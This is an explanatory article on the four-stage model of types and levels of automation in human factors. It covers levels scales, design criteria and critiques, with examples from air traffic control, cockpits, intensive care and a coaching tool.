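# The four-stage model of types and levels of automation

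## The design problem and the model in outline

The four-stage model of types and levels of automation is a procedure for deciding how to divide work between a machine and the person who operates it. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people perform with technical systems, and much of the work behind it comes from aviation. By the end of the 1990s, computers could take over some part of almost any task in a cockpit or an air traffic control centre. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions a designer should automate, and to what extent.

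In the four-stage model, the designer divides the job into four functions and sets a level of automation for each. Next, the designer evaluates each level, first by its effects on the operator and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

### What counts as automation

Parasuraman and his co-authors define automation broadly, as any device or system that does all or part of something a human operator used to do or conceivably could do.

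The words "in part" mean that the definition includes a computer that lists options for an operator and leaves the choice to her. Other definitions are stricter. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Taken literally, this excludes every system that advises and then waits, although the same chapter also includes a scale of automation levels.

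The 2000 definition adds the phrase "conceivably could" to an earlier version. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of two reports by a US expert panel on air traffic control, limited automation to functions that people had previously carried out. Under that definition, a function stops counting as automation once people no longer do it by hand. A car's electric starter motor was automation while drivers still cranked engines by hand, but today it is simply part of the car. Cruise control and autopilots still qualify because people still do those jobs manually too. The 2000 definition also covers functions that nobody has ever done manually, as long as somebody could. The designer of a wholly new system therefore faces the same questions as one who replaces an operator's existing task.

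### Two practices that fall short

Designers often automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to the operator. In its second report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the National Research Council panel rejected the idea that the availability of computer technology is in itself a reason to automate, and asked that the technology serve a legitimate need of the system or its operators.

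Parasuraman and colleagues object that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, when a computer starts to resolve conflicts between aircraft, the controller has less to work out, but she now has to watch the computer, recognise when it has gone wrong and know enough about the traffic to step in. If the computer is nearly always right, its errors are rare and unexpected events. The 1998 panel put detecting such events first in its list of skilled controllers' weaknesses.

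The other practice is to divide tasks by comparing what people and machines do well. Its usual form is the Fitts list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces it. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights, sounds and chemical traces, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering over the long term, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, applying force smoothly and precisely, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and reasoning deductively.

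Sheridan calls the list obviously out of date, because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories it assigns to humans. Specialists have met repeatedly to discuss a replacement but haven't agreed on one. He suggests this may be because the machines keep improving. In the late 1970s, television cameras could already work underwater in less light than the human eye needs, so part of the first item was no longer true.

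Even an updated list would have two other weaknesses. It assigns each function to either a person or a machine, which leaves out shared functions, such as a decision that the computer proposes and the operator approves. It also compares people and machines on the task as it exists before automation, although much of the trouble with automation comes from the task that exists afterwards.

Relative ability still has a place in the decision. In 1998 the National Research Council panel recommended that designers choose what to automate by recognising human strengths and compensating for human weaknesses, which is close to Fitts's reasoning. Designers can use such a comparison to identify candidates for automation, but not to decide how far to automate them or to predict how well the operator will monitor the machine once it has taken over.

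### Ten levels for one kind of function

The model's scale for how far automation goes comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote submersibles with mechanical arms and sensors, in jobs such as searching the sea floor and recovering objects. Many of these jobs differed each time, so a fixed automatic routine could not do them, and robots able to work entirely alone did not exist. The practical solution was to put a computer between the operator and the vehicle. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the operator gave instructions, the computer carried them out for a short while, and the operator watched and stepped in when necessary.

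A system of that sort is neither manual nor automatic, but people at the time tended to think every system was one or the other. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter that idea. The table paraphrases the ten levels as the 1998 panel printed them.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
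| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Reduces the options to a short list | Chooses from the short list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows the recommendation or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts by itself after a limited delay | May veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts by itself and always reports afterwards | Learns what the computer has done |
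| 8 | Acts by itself and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts by itself and reports when it judges a report worthwhile | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, taking no account of the human | Has no part in the function |

Up to level 4, the computer only gives advice. At level 5 it acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she objects in time. If she is distracted and doesn't respond, the computer therefore acts only at level 6. From level 7 upwards she cannot influence the decision, and the levels differ only in what she finds out about it.

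The National Research Council panel supposed in 1997 that most people would want an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. But it saw no single right level for most complex systems, and it noted that a pilot may change the level during a flight to suit the manoeuvre.

The National Research Council panel described its scales in 1998 as qualitative and relative, so the step from 5 to 6 is not necessarily equal in size to the step from 8 to 9.

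A larger limitation of the ten-level scale is that it describes only decisions. Every level concerns who produces the options, who picks one and who has a say before the computer acts on it. A radar display might merge data from several sensors, hide irrelevant aircraft and compute how soon two flights will meet. If it offered no advice on what to do, the scale would still place it at level 1, where the computer gives no help.

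### From one scale to four stages

The 1998 panel ran into this problem when it tried to apply the scale to air traffic control. It concluded that the ten levels best fitted the selection of decisions and actions, and it added two more scales.

One of them covered information. The panel named six things that a computer can do with raw data:

- filter it, so that the operator sees the relevant items first or sees nothing else;
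- distribute it to the particular people who need it;
- transform it, for instance by turning positions and speeds into a time to contact;
- attach an estimate of confidence to it;
- check sensors against one another;
- respond to the operator's own requests for information, at best in ordinary language.

A system with all six features had a high level of information automation, and a system with none had a low level.

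The panel's other new scale described how an action was carried out and had only two values, manual and automatic. It applied only at decision levels 2 to 4, where the computer did no more than advise. At these levels, a controller who accepts a suggested instruction can either speak it to the pilot or press a key to have the computer send it. From level 5 upwards, the computer carries out the action, so the controller no longer has this choice. The panel also proposed an upper limit on decision automation that depended on the task's uncertainty and risk, a forerunner of the ceilings discussed below.

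Two years later Parasuraman and colleagues turned the three scales into four. They divided the information scale in two, which separated the gathering of data from the work of drawing inferences from it, and they allowed a whole range of levels for the carrying out of an action. The result is four stages:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and registering data.
2. Information analysis: combining the data, inferring what they mean and predicting what comes next.
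3. Decision selection: choosing among possible courses of action.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

The first two stages make up information automation, the third is decision automation, and the fourth is action automation. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the set of four levels is the system's profile. In this model, the radar display above has a high level at the first two stages and a low level at the third.

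The division into stages is partly a convenience. As the 1998 panel acknowledged, acquiring information and selecting actions influence each other through feedback, in people and in machines. For example, an operator's current plan affects where she looks. The separation still helps designers because it shows that a machine can do nearly all the work of gathering and analyzing information without making any decisions, a combination that a single scale obscures.

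### What the designer tests for

The original ten-level scale is descriptive and gives no advice on which level to choose. Critics complained about this, although *Modeling Human–System Interaction* records that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant as design guidance. The 2000 paper adds criteria for choosing a level, and the primary ones are four consequences for human performance.

Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system and its surroundings, what it means and what will happen next. Complacency is monitoring the automation less than its reliability warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person stops using after a machine takes over the task.

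The last three contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator can no longer take over well because the automation has been doing the work. Wickens describes one way this happens in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013). An operator who relies too heavily on the machine stops noticing events. She also remembers an action less well if she did not come up with it herself, which psychologists call the generation effect. Both effects leave her less aware of the situation when the machine fails.

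The National Research Council panel put the danger in terms of time. It expected a controller who was less aware of the traffic and less practised in the manual skill to respond more slowly to a failure. Safety then depends on how far the time available exceeds the time she needs. Suppose that two aircraft will come too close in 60 seconds, and that a controller who has been handling the traffic herself needs 40 seconds to understand the problem and fix it. She has 20 seconds in hand. If months of automated control have stretched her 40 seconds to 70, she will be too late, even though nothing about the aircraft has changed. (The figures are only an illustration; the panel warned that the size of skill decline among controllers was not well known.)

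The secondary criteria concern the machine and its task, mainly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Designers can also consider other criteria at this point, such as how easily the new function fits into the rest of the system. These criteria are called secondary because they are applied after the primary ones, but failure to meet them can still lower the level of automation.

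### The flow chart, step by step

The authors arrange all this in a flow chart. For a designer or a reviewer it comes to six steps:

1. Choose one of the four stages.
2. Propose a level of automation for it.
3. Test that level against the four human-performance criteria, with experiments, simulations or models of the operator.
4. Raise or lower the level in the light of the results. This gives a provisional level or a range of levels.
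5. Test the provisional result against the reliability of the automation and the cost of errors.
6. Adjust it again, then return to the first step with the next stage.

After working through all four stages, the designer has a complete profile. She may need to repeat the process because the stages affect one another. For example, if she later raises the level of information analysis, the operator who approves decisions will work from the machine's inferences instead of the raw data, and the earlier test of the decision stage may no longer hold.

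The paper illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical case. Suppose tests show that human performance is better at level 4 than with manual work, but degrades above level 6. The provisional range is then levels 4 to 6. For decision selection, this means the computer may recommend one option, carry it out if the operator agrees, or carry it out unless she objects in time, but it may not act first and report afterwards.

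The second round of testing can narrow that range. If the recommendations are sometimes wrong and a wrong action does serious harm, the designer has grounds to stop at level 5, because at level 6 a single missed veto would let the harm happen. If operators also turn out to approve recommendations without examining them, the designer has grounds to stop at level 4. If the system is dependable and its errors are easy to undo, the designer could keep the whole range.

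The top of the range is the highest level that the criteria allow for the stage. The model gives the designer no reason to choose that level, and she may choose a lower one because of cost, the operators' preferences or caution. Two teams with the same test results could therefore choose level 4 and level 6 for the same function, and both would have followed the model correctly. The procedure also leaves open how the display should look, how much time the operator should get for a veto and how she should practise the skills that the machine has taken over.

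## Sorting a system's functions into the four stages

Before setting any levels, the designer needs a list of what the system has to do. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, adapted the four-stage model to software that helps people annotate written ideas. They recommend describing the tasks without yet deciding whether a person or a computer performs each one. They also warn that a coarse description hides possible ways of dividing the work, while a very fine one produces too many combinations to evaluate.

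The list should contain functions rather than devices, because one device often works at several stages. A ground proximity warning system measures the aircraft's height (information acquisition), calculates whether the ground is approaching too fast (information analysis) and, if it is, issues a "pull up" warning (decision selection). The pilot carries out the action by pulling back on the controls.

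### What belongs to each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues match each stage to a step in human thinking. Information acquisition corresponds to sensing, which covers turning the eyes or ears towards something, registering it and attending to it in preference to other things. At a low level of automation, the machine only moves a sensor. Civil air traffic radar, for example, scans the sky in a fixed pattern, while military radar may lock on to a target it has detected. At moderate levels, the machine also organises the incoming information, for example by listing flights in order of urgency or highlighting one on the controller's display. Filtering, in which the machine presents only the items it selects, is more complex.

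Information analysis corresponds to working memory and inference, or holding several facts in mind and drawing a conclusion from them. A simple form is extrapolation, as in cockpit predictor displays that show where a nearby aircraft is heading so the pilot doesn't have to imagine its course. At a higher level, the machine combines several variables into one picture or value. An example is the converging runway display aid, used by controllers who handle two streams of aircraft approaching runways that converge. It projects one aircraft's path onto the other's and shows the result on the radar display, so the controller doesn't have to do the projection in her head. She still has to decide whether to slow one of the aircraft down.

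Decision selection means choosing between options. Expert systems, which contain rules such as "if these conditions hold, do this", belong to this stage. Parasuraman and colleagues mention such systems in medicine, in military command and in planning routes around bad weather. They place the ground proximity warning system at level 4, because it recommends a single manoeuvre and the pilot may ignore it. A proposed system for combat aircraft is at level 7 in their scheme, because it would take control if the pilot did not.

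At the action implementation stage, the machine replaces the operator's hand or voice. The level of automation depends on how much of the physical work the operator still does. In air traffic control, a controller who has decided to hand off an aircraft to the next sector of airspace can press a key, and an automatic handoff transfers responsibility for it. On the flight deck, a pilot could press one key to load a flight plan sent from the ground instead of typing it in.

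A key press can mislead anyone doing the sorting, because approving a computer's recommendation may also take a single key. In a handoff, the controller makes the choice and the computer saves her some steps, whereas at level 5 of decision selection the computer makes the choice and the operator approves it. For the flight plan, the key press is purely action automation if a dispatcher on the ground drew up the plan. If a computer drew it up, the designer also has a decision function to record.

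### Highlighting and filtering

Highlighting and filtering both belong to information acquisition, and a specification might describe either one as "shows the controller the relevant traffic". Parasuraman and colleagues separate them because highlighting leaves the raw data visible, whereas filtering may not. If the computer brightens the label of one aircraft, the other labels stay on the screen, so the controller can still notice an aircraft that the computer wrongly failed to highlight. If the computer removes the aircraft it has classed as irrelevant, the display is tidier, but she may have no sign that an aircraft is missing.

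Some designs fall between filtering items and keeping them all visible. A list sorted by urgency keeps every item, but if it runs past the bottom of the screen, the items at the end are effectively hidden. A "show all" button keeps the data available, but the operator needs a reason to press it. A sensible test is whether an operator with no reason to look for an item would still see it. If she wouldn't, the designer should record the function as filtering.

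How a highlight is sorted also depends on the reason for it. A computer can brighten every aircraft below a certain height by reading a recorded value. To brighten two aircraft because they will soon come too close, it first has to predict their paths, which is information analysis. The designer then needs separate entries on her list for the prediction and the highlight. Parasuraman and colleagues' example, a highlight that marks a potential problem with an aircraft, may also need two entries.

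### Where analysis becomes decision

A computer that predicts what will happen and one that recommends what to do about it may use the same data and much of the same software. Parasuraman and colleagues separate the two because choosing between options, unlike inference alone, requires explicit or implicit assumptions about how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose hospital software estimates a 20 per cent chance that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This estimate is analysis. To recommend for or against antibiotics, the software also has to weigh the harm of leaving sepsis untreated against the harm of treating somebody who doesn't have it. Say one hospital counts the first harm as 9 units and the second as 1. The expected harm of withholding antibiotics is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and the expected harm of giving them is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the software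 recommends treatment. Another hospital worries more about side effects and resistant bacteria and counts needless treatment as 3 units. The expected harm of giving antibiotics rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than 1.8, so the software recommends against treatment.

If L is the harm of a missed case and H is the harm of needless treatment, the software should recommend treatment when the probability of sepsis exceeds H / (H + L). That threshold is 10 per cent in the first hospital and 25 per cent in the second. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that timely treatment prevents the harm of sepsis. The two hospitals could therefore use the same analysis software but still need different decision software.

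The values are easy to overlook when the software doesn't print a recommendation. If it replaces "20 per cent" with a red label reading "high risk", somebody chose the risk level at which the label turns red, probably with treatment in mind. Doctors who always treat patients with a red label are following a decision rule that the specification lists as analysis. The designer can catch this by asking what staff would do differently if the label changed but the estimate didn't.

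### One patient through all four stages

The sepsis patient can serve for the whole scheme. Imagine him in intensive care, where his blood pressure has begun to fall.

A bedside monitor measures blood pressure continuously and sounds an alert when it drops below a limit. This is information acquisition, since the monitor registers a value and directs the nurse's attention to it. Setting the limit requires a judgement about a trade-off, because a higher limit catches more real emergencies but produces more false alarms. However, the alert only prompts the nurse to look at the patient and doesn't favour one treatment over another, so it still fits better under acquisition.

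A diagnostic program then performs information analysis. It combines the pressure with the patient's temperature, heart rate and blood tests, and estimates that sepsis is a more likely cause than bleeding. At a lower level of automation, the program might only plot the trend in each reading and leave the doctor to work out the cause.

Another program recommends a drug to raise the pressure, with a starting dose. This is decision selection at level 4 if the doctor can accept the recommendation or order something else. An infusion pump then delivers the drug at the set rate, which is action implementation. If a nurse injected each dose by hand, this stage would be manual.

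The hospital can change any of these levels separately. It might keep the pump but drop the treatment program, so that the doctor chooses the drug and the machine only delivers it. Or it might connect the monitor to the pump and let a computer adjust the dose as the pressure changes. The pump would do the same physical work as before, but the computer would now choose the dose. A designer who listed only "infusion pump" would miss the added decision function.

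### A coaching tool rated 10, 10, 1 and 1

REsCUE, a tool for executive coaching, automates the four stages to unusually uneven degrees. Executive coaches help clients reflect on their work in one-to-one sessions, and try to read clients' posture and gestures as well as their words. Arakawa and Yakura first tried software that recognised emotions and picked out important remarks (*Human-AI communication for human-human communication*, 2022). Expert coaches began to ignore its output once it contradicted their own observation or intuition.

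REsCUE instead looks for moments when the client departs from their usual behaviour. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which represents that behaviour as a blend of several bell-shaped clusters and gives each moment a likelihood. The tool shows the coach the least likely moments as cues, next to the most likely ones as examples of the client's normal behaviour. The coach works out what the difference means, if anything.

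Arakawa and Yakura rate the tool at level 10 for both information acquisition and information analysis, because it collects and processes the behaviour independently of the coach. They rate it at level 1 for decision selection and action implementation, because the coach decides how to respond and asks the next question herself. Their reasons follow the model's criteria. A coach who is busy thinking of a good question may miss a gesture. They also consider the detector highly reliable, and a useless cue does little harm because the coach can ignore it. But expert coaches interpret behaviour well, software does it badly, and a wrong interpretation can mislead the session.

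The 10 for information analysis is hard to reconcile with the model's definitions, though. Arakawa and Yakura treat interpretation as the coach's work, done after analysis has finished, but in the 2000 model, working out what data mean is itself analysis. For example, when a client takes a personal organiser out of his briefcase, REsCUE can detect an unusual movement, but an expert coach may infer why he did it at that moment. The system and the coach have each done part of the analysis, which suggests an intermediate level.

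Where interpretation is counted also affects how systems compare. Like REsCUE, the emotion recogniser that the coaches ignored analysed behaviour without the coach's help and left the response to her. Under the paper's rating method, both could receive 10, 10, 1 and 1, and the profiles would not show the difference that Arakawa and Yakura consider decisive. If interpretation counts as analysis, the emotion recogniser has a higher level at that stage than REsCUE, and the profiles show what the designers changed.

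Some systems do the opposite, automating decisions and leaving actions to people. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) report a telephone survey that asked more than 8,000 employees in Germany how often technology gave them instructions, such as the next step in their work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average was 2.28 for information and communication technology and 2.24 for machines. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of workplace automation takes place at the decision stage, while people carry out the actions.

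The survey question can't fully establish that, because a warehouse worker whose screen shows which shelf to visit may not know whether software or a manager chose it. The averages are also well below the middle of the scale. Still, the arrangement is a real possibility, and designers need to be able to describe it.

### How far the stages hold up

Parasuraman and colleagues concede that their four stages greatly simplify human cognition. The stages overlap in time, and people often work in cycles of perceiving and acting instead of moving from one stage to the next. A doctor may give fluid to a patient with low blood pressure partly to see how he responds, so the action is also a way of acquiring information. Parasuraman and colleagues defend the simplification on practical grounds, since they wanted a structure that helps designers and did not set out to settle how the mind works.

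In their reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether that is enough. They agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this could explain why the models' predictions don't match what happens in practice. They would also like models based on teamwork and trust. Their complaint is more about prediction than sorting. A designer can separate a diagnosis from a prescription without a correct theory of the mind, as long as other people would separate them the same way. The REsCUE ratings suggest that they sometimes won't, so a profile should include a sentence on what the designer counted under each stage.

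Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to dividing functions between people and machines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the type of list Fitts made famous.) Such methods, they argue, treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over a task and everything around it stays the same. But automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of whether people or machines do each task with "How do we make them get along together?"

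Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2000 paper, because Parasuraman and colleagues had already made the same point that automation changes what people do. They defended the model against these critics in 2008. Their procedure also tests how people perform with the automation in place, which would be pointless if the work stayed the same.

Dekker and Woods's objection does bear on the list of functions. Suppose a designer draws up her list by watching nurses give drugs by hand. The list won't include programming the pump, checking its rate against the doctor's order or dealing with a blocked line, because those tasks exist only once there is a pump. She may discover them when she tests a prototype, but by then she has already chosen levels for an incomplete list. A better practice is to write a second list that describes the job as it will be with the automation, and to sort the new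 functions as well. The German survey points to wider changes in the work: employees who received more instructions from information and communication technology also reported more repetition and less freedom to organise their work. (A survey taken at one time can't show that the instructions caused either.)

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that levels of autonomy are an incomplete and insufficient model for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because the concept doesn't adequately account for interdependence, the ways team members rely on one another. Mackeprang and colleagues summarise this line of work as the view that many joint activities don't separate cleanly into functions, and that designers should support the dependence between people and machines instead of allocating tasks.

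This objection holds despite the paper's statement that automation changes human activity. Suppose two treatment programs are both at level 4. One shows which readings led to its recommendation and lets the doctor add that she has already given fluid. The other displays only a drug and a dose. They can have the same profile, although the doctor can check and correct only the first. The profile's four levels don't record what the doctor needs to know about the program's work or what information the program needs from her. A designer has to add this for every point at which work passes between doctor and program.

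She still has reason to use the stages, because she has to know that the program recommends treatments as well as diagnosing before she can say what the doctor needs in order to check it. Mackeprang and colleagues also kept the four-stage framework. They set out both objections and reviewed several alternatives built around joint activity, but found that none of these gave clear guidance for design. That was one team's judgement in 2019 about one kind of software. It shows that the stages are a workable place to start, but it doesn't answer Johnson and his co-authors.

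## Choosing and comparing levels within each stage

Once the designer has sorted the functions by stage, she has to propose a level of automation for each function. For decision selection, she can choose one from the ten-level scale. For the other three stages, Parasuraman and colleagues gave examples of lower and higher automation but no numbered list.

Some later researchers have extended the ten-level scale beyond decision making. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, a 2025 survey of engineers, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues present the levels as applying to all four stages, even though they define the two ends as full human and full computer decision making. Arakawa and Yakura similarly rated their coaching tool at level 10 for information acquisition. The ends of the scale transfer fairly well, because a machine can do all of the sensing or none of it, but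 the middle levels do not. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, and it is hard to see what a veto would mean for a radar that is registering an aircraft.

### A separate scale for each stage

A project within SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, wrote a new scale for each stage. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes how Save's team worked from both theory and 26 examples of automated functions, some in aircraft and some on the ground. Save and Feuerberg published the detailed definitions in 2012.

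| Stage | Levels above zero | Level zero | Top level | Example of a function at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 5 (A1 to A5) | The person gathers information unaided | Full automation support | A cockpit display of other traffic on the airport surface |
| Information analysis | 5 (B1 to B5) | The person works it out in her head | Full automation support | A tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft |
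| Decision selection | 6 (C1 to C6) | The person decides | Fully automatic decision making | A tool that advises controllers how to space arriving aircraft |
| Action implementation | 8 (D1 to D8) | The person acts and controls by hand | Full automation of a sequence of actions | An autopilot that flies an avoidance manoeuvre |

At level 1 of every scale, the person has only an "artefact" to help her, which could be as simple as pencil and paper. Automation starts at level 2. The action scale is the longest because it has several levels for supporting a person through a sequence of actions and several more for performing the sequence for her.

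A design change can raise the level of automation at one stage without changing it at another. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tells the pilot to make a specific manoeuvre when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by following the display. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it instead. Save puts both versions at C4 for decision selection, because the computer picks the manoeuvre in both. For action implementation, the manual version is at D2 (step-by-step support) and the Airbus version is at D6 (medium-level automation of the sequence).

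Save rates the new mode at D6, two levels below the top, because the crew still has to watch the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot, and must talk to the controller and resume the flight once the danger has passed. He disagrees with some people outside the cockpit who concluded that the mode took the pilot out of the loop.

Level 4 means different things on the two scales. On Save's scale, C4 is "low-level automatic decision making", so the computer has made a decision. On the original ten-level scale, level 4 is only a recommendation, as with the ground proximity warning system. The systems with these ratings, however, both announce a single urgent manoeuvre to a pilot who is expected to carry it out. A specification that uses "level 4" must therefore also name the scale.

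### When the lower level works better

Save's examples include two cases in which the higher level was the worse choice. Some conflict detection tools check for conflicts only when the controller asks, for instance before clearing an aircraft to climb. Others check continuously and raise alerts themselves, which is a higher level of information analysis. According to the validation reports Save reviewed, the continuous tools gave better support in fairly simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, predictions were less accurate and nuisance alerts made the continuous tools less useful, so the on-request tools were the better compromise.

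The other case is an arrival manager, a tool that plans the order and timing of landings. One version marked an aircraft with a "G" if it needed to gain two minutes or more, or "LL" if it needed to lose six or more. A more directive version gave an exact ground speed and the time to begin the descent. In principle, the second version would have produced a more orderly stream of aircraft if controllers had followed it strictly. But the terrain and airspace at the test site often ruled out the smooth descents it required, and the controllers preferred the vaguer advice. A controller who was told only that an aircraft had to lose six minutes could slow it down or bring it down early in steps, whereas she could only ignore an exact speed that she couldn't use.

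Save gives no figures for either comparison, so a designer can't tell how large the differences were. But the comparisons suggest that designers should choose the level for each site, since the same conflict detector could warrant a higher level over one region than over another.

In Save's sample, the aircraft systems clustered at action implementation and the controllers' tools at the two information stages. He attributes this to the jobs, because pilots do more physical controlling, while controllers mostly monitor, plan and communicate. Counting only automated actions misses most of what computers do for controllers, so the separate scales also correct the common impression that cockpits are more automated than control rooms.

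### One number for a whole system

Planners and regulators usually want a single level for a system. SESAR JU's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, an appendix to the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan (ATM is air traffic management), sets targets on a scale that starts at 0 and describes the human role at each level from 1 to 4:

- Level 1, "enhanced decision-maker": automation shows the feasible options and the human makes every decision.
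- Level 2, "director": automation works out the best solution, and the human can improve it and has the final say.
- Level 3, "supervisor": the human decides which tasks or aircraft the automation handles, and can override it.
- Level 4, "safeguarder": the system runs by itself under human supervision, and suggests a return to level 3 or lower when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

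In terms of the four-stage model, moving from level 1 to level 2 increases decision automation, because the system recommends one option instead of offering a set. From level 3, the automation also carries out actions. The two information stages barely appear in these role descriptions, but the plan relies on them, since its tools for reaching level 2 include attention guidance and trajectory prediction. The targets are level 0 across Europe by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045.

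Where a system uses AI, the roadmap links its levels to those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to the roadmap, high automation of simple tasks should be possible without AI, so a high level of automation does not imply a high level of AI. EASA took its categories more directly from the four-stage model. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency's first guidance classified Level 1 AI by the same four functions.

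The newest version is a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the agency's AI concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026. Level 1 is "human augmentation/assistance", Level 2 is "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" and Level 3 is "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. At Level 1A the AI improves a person's perception and understanding, and at Level 1B it helps the person make a decision or choose an action. At Level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions itself, but the human can override it.

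As a system moves up this ladder, it also moves through the stages, from information at 1A to decision support at 1B and then to decisions and actions at Level 2. That makes the ladder simple to apply, but it hides differences between systems on the same rung. A program that tidies a display and a program that diagnoses a fault unaided could both be 1A. Sheridan, who helped create the original levels, has had similar doubts about single ladders. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him citing the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

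### Comparing two designs

A designer who keeps the full profile has a different problem, because she may need to know which of two profiles is the more automated. Human factors researchers compare whole systems by their degree of automation, a ranking in which both higher levels and later stages count as more. It rests on three rules, each of which assumes that the systems are otherwise equal:

1. A higher level is more automation than a lower one.
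2. Automation of a later stage is more than automation of an earlier one.
3. It follows that a system with higher levels and more automated stages has more automation.

The rules give four kinds of comparison. The table uses only two levels above manual, low and high.

| What differs | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Low at information analysis | High at information analysis | B |
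| Stage only | High at information analysis | High at decision selection | B |
| Level and stage, in the same direction | Low at information analysis | High at decision selection | B |
| Level and stage, in opposite directions | High at information analysis | Low at decision selection | Cannot be ranked |

The Airbus version of TCAS has a higher degree of automation than the manual version. Both gather and analyse the same information, and both are at C4 for decision selection, but the Airbus version is at D6 for action implementation and the manual version is at D2. Because the Airbus version is higher at one stage and lower at none, the two can be ranked without knowing how large the gap between D2 and D6 is.

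Two designs for treating the sepsis patient from the previous section cannot be ranked by how automated they are, because one has a higher level of automation and the other automates a later stage. Both use the same monitor and pump. In the first, a program combines the patient's readings and makes the diagnosis without help, and the doctor chooses the treatment, so information analysis is highly automated and decision selection is manual. In the second, the doctor makes the diagnosis and types it in, and a program lists several suitable treatments, so information analysis is manual and decision selection has a low level of automation.

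It may seem that scoring the levels would settle the matter. But the scale is ordinal, which means that it gives an order and no distances, like finishing places in a race. Any set of scores is acceptable as long as it keeps the order that the rules require. Here are two:

| Level and stage | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low at information analysis | 1 | 1 |
| High at information analysis | 3 | 2 |
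| Low at decision selection | 2 | 3 |
| High at decision selection | 4 | 4 |

Both columns satisfy the rules, because high scores more than low at the same stage and decision selection scores more than information analysis at the same level. Yet in the first column the diagnosis program scores 3 and the treatment program 2, while in the second these scores are reversed. Choosing between the columns would require measuring how much automation each step adds, in a unit that works for both diagnoses and treatments. The researchers who set out the rules doubted that anyone could do this, and none of the experiments they ranked compared such a pair.

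EASA's ladder would class the diagnosis program as 1A and the treatment program as 1B, which ranks the treatment program higher. But the ladder puts stage before level by convention, so the ranking isn't evidence that a doctor with a list of treatments is more likely to lose track of her patient than a doctor whose computer makes the diagnosis.

The rule about later stages also has a weakness, because it compares stages "at the same level". Most people could agree on what that means if the only levels were low and high, but they might not agree when using Save's scales. B3 is the third of five levels and C3 is the third of six, and nothing in the scales makes them equal.

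Ranking designs by degree of automation is still useful when it can be done, because pooled experiments associate a higher degree with better routine performance and poorer performance after a failure. The designer then knows which effects to look for, though she still has to decide which design to build. When two designs can't be ranked, she has to test both for their effects on the operator.

### Levels that change during use

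Parasuraman and colleagues allow the level of automation at a stage to change with the situation while the system is in use, which is known as adaptive automation. In their example, an engine fails during take-off, and the crew must either stop on the runway or continue into the air. Above a critical speed, V1, it is too late to stop safely. The level of automation for this decision could depend on how much time is available. If the engine fails well below V1, the level could stay low, with the computer reporting the fault and the captain choosing. If it fails just before V1, the captain may have less than a second, and a high level would let the computer decide.

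Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, distinguish three kinds of trigger for the change: an event in the task, such as the engine failure; operator performance outside an acceptable range; and a bodily measure of the operator's mental state.

They prefer physiological measures for highly automated work. An operator who mostly watches takes few actions that a computer could score, and by the time her performance drops, her attention has already lapsed. Brain activity can be recorded continuously without interrupting her, but the equipment is awkward to wear and a noisy workplace makes the signals harder to read.

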